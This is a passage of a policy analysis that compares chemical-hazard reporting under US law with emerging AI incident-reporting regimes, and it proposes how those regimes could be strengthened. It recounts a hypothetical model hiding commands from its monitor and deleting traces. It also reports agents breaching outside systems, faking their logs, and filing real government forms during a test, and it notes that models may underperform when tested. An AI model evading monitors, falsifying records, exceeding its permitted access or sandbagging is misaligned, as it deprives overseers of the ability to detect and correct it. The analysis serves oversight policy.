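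The number probably overstates how much serious danger companies had concealed. A company reached the $1 million ceiling after 167 animal studies, and could then report doubtful ones for free to protect itself against later penalties. Companies and the EPA had also disagreed about what had to be reported. The agency planned a second phase, on environmental contamination, but first had to rewrite its unclear guidance. It concluded that applying new guidance to old files made little sense, and ended the program in May 1996 without the second phase.

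### DuPont and PFOA

Some information remained unreported after the audit. In 2004, the EPA accused DuPont of withholding information about perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), which the company used to make some of its Teflon products at a plant in West Virginia. According to the agency, DuPont had learned in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and knew by 1991 that local drinking water contained more PFOA than the company's own safety guideline allowed.

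The EPA got much of this evidence from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who was suing DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle had died near the plant. He obtained company documents through the lawsuit and sent many of them to the agency in 2001. If the farmer hadn't sued, the agency might not have learned of them for many more years.

The EPA (2005) announced a settlement on 14 December 2005:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
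| --- | --- |
| Civil penalty | $10.25 million |
| Research into whether nine DuPont products break down into PFOA | $5 million |
| Safer chemistry teaching in local schools | $1.25 million |
| Total | $16.5 million |

Seven of the eight violations concerned section 8(e). They involved information about human health, contamination and animal toxicity that DuPont obtained between 1981 and 2004. The agency found the evidence for four of the eight only after it began its case, which suggests that an investigation can uncover much more than the violations that prompted it.

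DuPont admitted no guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times article *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The company had argued that the information didn't show a substantial risk. It could fairly argue this about the 1981 blood test, which showed that the fetus had been exposed, not that it had been harmed. But the EPA could have assessed the evidence two decades earlier if DuPont had submitted it.

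The penalty was the largest of its kind the EPA had ever obtained, but it was about 0.04 percent of DuPont's annual sales, which were over $25 billion. At $25,000 a day, the penalty for one report withheld from 1981 to 2004 could in theory have reached about $200 million, although a five-year time limit on such penalties might have reduced this considerably. In 2010 DuPont paid another $3.3 million over 57 more alleged reporting violations.

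The delay mattered because regulators were still working out how much PFOA was safe to drink. Under a 2002 order, DuPont had to provide clean water to the plant's neighbors if theirs contained more than 150 parts per billion of PFOA. A 2006 order cut that level to 0.5, and since 2017 it has been 0.07. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* attributes the 2006 change to newer science on the chemical's health effects. With earlier reports, scientists could have started looking for a safe level sooner, though they wouldn't necessarily have found the right one in 1981.

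### Chemicals that nobody has tested

Section 8(e) requires companies to report bad test results, but it doesn't require them to run tests. In 2005 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that companies didn't have to test a new chemical before submitting it for the EPA's review unless a specific rule required it. Five years later, the EPA's inspector general found that most of these submissions contained no data on toxicity or on what happens to the chemical in the environment. The inspector general also found that the EPA's performance figures counted new chemicals as posing no risk when information was missing (EPA, 2010).

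Wagner (2004) argues in *Commons Ignorance* that environmental law rewards this ignorance, because companies that study the harm they cause may face more regulation. The solvent maker with the rat study has to notify the EPA and might lose customers. A competitor that makes a similar solvent but has never tested it has nothing to report. The prudent-person standard doesn't help, because it covers only information that a company should know it has, which excludes the results of experiments it never ran.

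Companies have other reasons to test their chemicals. They can face lawsuits, and European rules require safety data for most chemicals sold there in quantities of at least one ton a year. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required it to reach a conclusion about each new chemical before the chemical goes on sale. But American law still does not impose a general duty on companies to test their chemicals.

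### Accidental releases

Another reporting duty applies after a chemical accident. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board, is an independent federal agency that investigates such accidents and recommends changes, but can't impose them or issue fines. Congress told the board in 1990 to set up a reporting rule, but it didn't until 2020, after a court ordered it to.

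The owner or operator of a plant must report an accidental release of a hazardous substance into the air within eight hours if it causes any of the following:

- a death;
- an injury that requires a hospital stay;
- property damage of $1 million or more.

If chlorine escapes at 2 a.m. and a hospital admits an exposed worker, the company has until 10 a.m. to report the release. The eight hours start at the release, so the company can't gain time by investigating the cause first. If it has already called the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, it can send the board that call's reference number instead of a new report.

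The rule doesn't cover near misses. If a valve fails and the chlorine drifts away without hurting anyone or causing much damage, the company doesn't have to report it to the board, although it may have to call the hotline because of the amount released. Investigators may therefore not learn about a faulty valve until it fails again and injures someone.

### Confidentiality claims

The EPA considers section 8(e) notices to be health and safety information, which companies generally can't keep secret. But they can withhold from the public details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. A company that claims confidentiality sends the agency a complete copy and a public copy with the confidential parts blanked out.

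Companies have often blanked out the chemical's name, so a worker could read that a substance had caused tumors in rats but be unable to find out whether she handled it. A 1992 report commissioned by the EPA found confidentiality claims in more than 25 percent of notices, according to EDF, an environmental group. Of those notices, 80 percent concealed the chemical's identity, which amounts to at least a fifth of all notices. In fiscal years 2006 to 2009, companies claimed secrecy for more than 40 percent of the chemicals in their notices, according to an advocacy group's statement carried by Common Dreams (2010).

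The EPA held that a chemical's identity is part of the health data and usually shouldn't be secret, but it had to challenge confidentiality claims one at a time. According to the same statement, it reviewed an average of 14 a year out of thousands, and had always found that the identities didn't qualify for protection. The 2016 amendments require it to review at least a quarter of companies' confidentiality claims. Earthjustice's *Trump's EPA sued for concealing health studies, violating its chemical laws* reported that the EPA had since completed these reviews for only 27 new-chemical applications. Earthjustice represented the groups suing the agency, so it had an interest in stressing the failure.

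The EPA can also keep the public uninformed by not posting the notices. The Intercept (2021) revealed that the agency had stopped posting them under the first Trump administration, affecting 1,240 chemicals according to the headline. The agency blamed a lack of resources, while observers of the industry suspected pressure from manufacturers. In early 2022, the EPA said it would start posting notices again. Companies still had to file within 30 days during the gap, but that didn't guarantee that anyone read the notices. The Intercept reported that the EPA's own staff also had trouble getting access to them, and one employee described them as going into a "black hole" without being evaluated.

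## Where candor gaps remain

Most AI laws don't require companies to report alarming test results, as chemical laws do, and they generally give officials less power to check what a company reports. The first table compares what triggers a report and how soon it is due. The second compares how each regime enforces honest reporting.

| Regime | Trigger | Clock | Unreleased models or products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
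| EU | Serious incident with a listed harm; under the code, a model going on the market | 2 to 15 days under the code, once the company knows its model was involved | Disputed if use is purely internal |
| California | Four kinds of critical safety incident; scheduled summaries | 15 days from discovery | Covered |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Covered |
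| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Covered |
| South Korea | A covered model; an incident | 24 hours for incidents, in the latest draft | Doubtful |
| China | Launch of a public chatbot; harmful cybersecurity incident | Before launch; usually 4 hours for incidents | Outside the chatbot rules |
| Aviation | Defect that has caused or could cause a listed problem | 24 hours from determination | Covered during design approval, though the rule is unfinished |
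| Nuclear | Listed events, including conditions that could have disabled a safety system | 1, 4 or 8 hours | License applicants must give complete information |
| Chemicals | Information that reasonably supports a finding of substantial risk | 30 days from obtaining it | Covered, including research chemicals |

| Regime | Completeness | Power to check | Protection for those who report | Maximum penalty |
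| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Fines for incomplete answers to requests | Can demand documents and evaluate models | EU whistleblower rules | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Ban on false or misleading statements | Subpoenas, but no power to test | Employees who manage critical risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Same as California | Attorney General's investigations | None in the Act | $1 million, then $3 million |
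| Illinois | Same as California | Annual audits from 2028, with redactions | Employees | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea | No specific rule | Ministry investigations, rare in the grace period | None in the Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China | Higher penalties if an incomplete incident report causes significant harm | Inspections and trials of the chatbot | Leniency for companies that report on time | Set by other laws |
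| Aviation | Ban on knowingly omitting material facts from covered records | Design reviews | Confidential reports to NASA; whistleblower law | $1 million per disclosure violation; loss of the certificate |
| Nuclear | Complete and accurate in all material respects | Resident inspectors | Whistleblower law | Daily fines; loss of the license |
| Chemicals | Later results also reportable | Inspections, subpoenas and test orders | Whistleblower law | Nearly $50,000 a day; prosecution |

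The EU has the largest fines for AI developers and the broadest power to check their claims, but it normally requires them to report incidents only after harm has occurred. The American states cover unreleased models but can't test them. In *United States*, Tam also describes a narrower Connecticut law that covers companies' internal channels for reporting risks and protects whistleblowers.

The table has no row for the US federal government because no federal statute requires these reports. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting them to federal officials. Ignoring the statement would apparently not break any reporting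 law.

### One finding under every regime

At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April 2027, an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco discovers that the company's newest model has been evading monitoring. For eleven days, while writing ordinary software for the company, the model ran some commands through a process that the monitor didn't record and then deleted the traces. The hidden commands only made the work faster. Nobody was harmed, and nothing left the company's network.

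The company trained this model from scratch, hasn't released it and uses it only in California. It sells older models in all the places below and has signed the EU's code of practice.

| Authority | Deadline | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois: Attorney General and emergency agency | Thursday 8 April, 9 a.m. | Whether the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York: DIGIT | Thursday 8 April, 9 a.m. | The same |
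| California: Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 20 April | The same |
| EU: AI Office | Probably none; Saturday 10 April on the broadest reading | Whether the Act covers the model, and whether a harmless event can count |
| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Probably none; 5 May if the final notice keeps the one-month rule for new risks | Whether the model is covered before the company offers it to anyone |
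| China | None | Little: the model isn't public there, and the event did no harm |
| US federal government | None | Little: no statute applies |
| United Kingdom | None | Little: testing is voluntary |

The three state deadlines depend on whether Monday's evidence is enough for a reasonable belief, and on the same phrase about catastrophic risk. The company could argue that its model took a shortcut, as models often do, and that a shortcut doesn't make a mass killing more likely. An official could answer that the statutes list evading the developer's control as a route to catastrophe, and that a model able to hide for eleven days could have done something much worse. The official's argument seems stronger, but no official can make it unless the company decides to report.

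If the company decides that no incident report is due, the event should still appear in its summaries of the risks from internal use. The state laws require its framework to cover models that get around oversight. If it last filed in California on 1 April, its next summary there would normally be due on 1 July. Its New York summary would be due on 30 July, almost 17 weeks after the discovery. Either summary might describe the event in one vague sentence.

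The EU's five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the Commission's guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding. The company could also deny that a model bypassing a monitor on its own network is a breach. If the company later sells the model in Europe, it must describe the model's tendencies in its model report, and the AI Office should learn of the episode then.

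The older industries would have to report a comparable discovery under stricter rules, even if no one had been injured. If the control software for a reactor's emergency cooling had been bypassing its own alarms in a way that could have stopped the cooling, the operator would have to call the NRC by 5 p.m. on Monday. An aircraft manufacturer would have 24 hours to report after determining that similar software in its delivered airplanes could interfere with the flight controls. A chemical company with test results showing a substantial risk would have until 5 May.

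### Near misses

In 2026 Anthropic tested a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found and submitted the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode voluntarily.

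Fischer and Presta found that, as of 30 November, no breakout had clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. A government would still want to know about breakouts, if only because the next one might do more damage. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses.

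Companies worry that a broader duty would bury officials in trivial reports. Suppose a developer's agents perform a million tasks a day and break some rule in one task out of 10,000. That makes 36,500 events a year. If an official spent an hour on each, the state would need about 20 full-time staff for this one company, and they might miss an important report.

A legislature could require separate reports only for a short list of serious events, as the FAA does for aircraft defects, rather than for every broken rule. The list could include three events: a model disables its monitoring, copies its own weights, or enters an outside system without permission. A company can usually establish these facts without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It could report less serious events as totals in its quarterly summary, so officials would still notice if they became more common. Companies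 would argue about borderline cases, as they already do about the meaning of "materially increased."

A company may also hesitate to report a near miss that reveals its own carelessness. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors, which would reduce or remove penalties for companies that report early and candidly. NASA's reporting system offers pilots something similar, but not for deliberate violations or crimes. An AI safe harbor would need limits like these, or a company could run reckless tests and then protect itself from penalties by reporting them.

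### Adverse test results

A duty to report bad results could discourage testing, a familiar problem in chemical law. An AI developer could skip an uplift trial or choose one that its model was likely to pass.

The simplest answer is to require testing as well as reporting. The EU already requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, so a company can't lawfully avoid a bad result by not testing. A law could also let an outsider choose some of the tests. Developers also have their own reasons to test, since they need to know which safeguards a product requires before they sell it. They would have less incentive to avoid testing if a report didn't automatically block a release, just as a notice to the EPA doesn't block sales.

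Deciding which results should trigger a report is harder. Researchers don't agree on how much help a model can give a novice before the danger becomes unacceptable, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. A legislature that sets a numerical threshold this year might well need to revise it next year.

Lawmakers could instead tie reporting to the company's own decisions. Developers' safety frameworks often sort dangerous abilities into tiers. A law could require a report whenever a test leads a company to move a model to a higher tier, add a major safeguard or postpone a release. These decisions leave dated records that a court can examine. But a company could avoid reporting by writing vague tiers or putting off the decision. ARI has proposed letting federal agencies start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards,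 which would make this harder to do as the science improves.

Chemical law sets no numerical threshold, relying instead on a general standard and the EPA's guidance on what usually meets it. The same approach would probably work for the hypothetical uplift trial, in which untrained people did far better with the model's help. It would work less well for a slight improvement in a small trial, where honest experts could disagree about whether the result met the standard.

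### Unreleased models

Reports on unreleased models could leak. Competitors might then learn what a company is about to sell, and a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitor could help someone else's model do the same. The risk grows with every office that receives a copy, and under the state laws, offices in three states could soon hold reports of the same incident.

But the company doesn't have to put everything in its first report. It could give the date, what the model did and why the event might be dangerous, and leave out the model's design and the exact method of evasion. Officials who need the details could read them at the company's offices, as auditors in Illinois may have to. The three states already exempt incident reports from their public records laws. A secure federal office that received one report and shared it with the states would reduce the risk further, but no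 federal office has the authority to do this yet.

Another objection is cost. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company saying that stronger security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extending such requirements could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller rivals can't absorb the expense as easily. Kimura accepted that the protections may be needed anyway.

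Kimura's point is stronger for duties to monitor and secure models than for duties to report what a company has already found. Even if reporting an AI incident took 270 hours, ten times the EPA's estimate for a first notice about a chemical, the expense would be tiny for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

GovAI also recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Such a statute should specify who must report when an outsider runs the test. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and according to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The outside lab may have the logs, but the developer knows more about the model and can change it. The safest rule would require both to report and let them file jointly.

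### Omissions

The three American laws ban misleading statements but don't require companies' submissions to be complete. In a short incident report, a company could accurately write that its model "bypassed a logging process" and leave out that this went on for eleven days. The NRC could penalize a nuclear operator for a material omission alone, but California's Attorney General would have to show that the omission made the statement misleading.

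A duty of completeness could delay companies' disclosures, because the safest way to avoid leaving something out is to finish investigating first. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation ended.

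The remedy is to require a company to report what it knows at the deadline and then send updates, as the EU's code and the NRC's rules do. The three state laws make amendments optional. If the law required them, a company could file a brief report after 72 hours without fear, and it would have to correct the report if it learned that it was wrong.

Companies would also fear penalties for honest mistakes, particularly if an evaluation that looked unimportant in April turned out to matter in July. The same concern led the FAA to drop its proposed ban on honest misstatements. A legislature could define materiality by what the company knew when it filed, and reserve large fines for knowing omissions. For other omissions, an order to correct the record might be enough.

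### Inspection

Officials need a way to discover what a company didn't report. Most of the AI regimes let them ask questions or sue, but few let them inspect a model or its logs without the company's cooperation. Britain has the same problem despite its well-funded testing institute. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's approach.

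More powers may achieve little if regulators lack the expertise to use them. The AI units in New York and Brussels are small, and even the NRC's resident inspectors missed the importance of the warning signs at Davis-Besse. A state employee with access to a million lines of agent logs might easily overlook the eleven days of hidden commands.

This objection is serious, but it's mainly an argument for hiring experts or paying outside evaluators. Inspections can also work without examining everything. If officials read the logs from a few randomly chosen days each year, a company would run some risk of exposure every time it didn't report an incident.

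Inspectors also need evidence, so GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which would have helped Hugging Face. The brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI excluded the weeks in which it might have noticed the first signs, and a mandatory investigation would prevent a company from doing that.

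### Where the comparison with older industries fails

Aviation and nuclear regulators can withhold or revoke permission to operate. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing far more than any fine for late disclosure would have. An American AI developer needs no comparable license, so a rule copied from aviation or nuclear law wouldn't put the same pressure on it to disclose. The EU comes closest to having this power, because the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

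The older industries also have settled ways to measure danger. An aircraft engineer can compare a failure rate with a numerical limit, but no similar limit exists for the catastrophic risk from a model that deletes its logs. Engineers can check their estimates against decades of accidents and failures. AI developers have only a few years of incidents and no catastrophe to check against, so any percentage they put on catastrophic risk is largely a judgment.

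Chemical reporting is a closer match. Companies report results whose implications for human health are uncertain, and the EPA then assesses them. But another laboratory can usually buy or make a chemical and repeat the test, whereas outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. A chemical also stays the same for decades, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. A summary that arrives 16 weeks late may therefore describe a model the company has already replaced.

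Some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their logs. A developer can therefore file an honest report based on false records. Regulators in older industries have little experience with this problem, because the machines there don't hide their defects from engineers.

These differences make it risky to borrow numerical limits. They matter much less for event reports, because regulators can't build up accident data unless companies report accidents.

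### OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after it acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had fought the bill's predecessor and hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

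Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's two-part proposal. Developers would have to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass an outside organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development to prevent models from getting around internal security controls.

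The first part would address an important weakness in reporting laws, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. It would also cover some near misses, because it would count conduct that *could* compromise confidential information. But OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, and its published wording includes no duty to report what the monitoring finds. Unless lawmakers also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect another breach like the one at Hugging Face and not have to report it to the state.

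The first part wouldn't cover the model that hid its commands for eleven days, because the model was in routine use and threatened no outside organization. The second part might have helped prevent the episode, but California wouldn't have learned of the episode through it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI. *Business Insider* journalist Pranav Dixit, cited by The Next Web, was more cynical, observing that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both views can be right, and OpenAI's motives don't affect whether the amendment would work. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's definition hasn't changed since.

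### California's November recommendations

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the Governor of California on 18 November, announced a much broader set of proposals. State officials drew them up with four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Under the proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves, and independent organizations would test models throughout training, development and deployment.

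Each of the two proposals would close some gaps more fully than others.

| Gap | OpenAI's request | California's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near misses | Monitoring for conduct that could expose outsiders' confidential information | Broader incident reporting, within 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Adverse test results | Not addressed | Independent testing, with the findings sent to the state |
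| Unreleased models | Monitoring in training and evaluation; stronger internal security | Standards and testing from training onward; disclosure of computing used to automate AI development |
| Omissions | Not addressed | Unredacted findings; protection for more whistleblowers |
| Inspection | Not addressed | Licensed evaluators with access to models |

The proposal on test results would change the most. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed evaluators would need sufficient access to the models and would have to give regulators unredacted findings, unlike the auditors in Illinois. If an evaluator ran the hypothetical uplift trial under California's plan, the state would get the result even if the developer wanted to keep it private. The plan would do less about a trial the developer ran itself, unless the new standards also required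 the developer to share its results.

Evaluators also need some independence from the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want the state to be able to revoke an evaluator's license for lack of independence or expertise. They also suggest that state officials consider assigning evaluators to companies. Assignment seems the better protection, because an evaluator wouldn't have to please a developer to get its next job.

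The experts would cut California's deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the count began when the engineer made the discovery on Monday 5 April, the report would be due by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, a day before New York's and Illinois's deadlines. But if the Legislature kept the condition about catastrophic risk, the company could still decide that it had nothing to report, so the list of reportable events matters more than the number of hours.

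The experts would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A contractor who saw the deleted logs could then tell the Attorney General if the company left them out of its report, and an engineer could do so after changing jobs.

The most publicized proposal would let California officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. This would give the state some of the leverage the FAA has when it grounds an airplane. But officials can only shut down a model they know is dangerous, so the power would depend on the less publicized reporting duties.

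None of this is law. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for the legislation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He would like a special session because a law passed in one could take effect immediately, but he leaves office on 4 January.

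The new Legislature meets on 7 December for about two hours, then breaks until the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, told KALW that a special session in December was unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

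Newsom predicted in KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) that leaving the work to his successor would delay it by five or six months. If he is right, a company that discovers in April 2027 that its model has been evading its monitor will still apply the present definitions and be the first to judge whether California needs to know.
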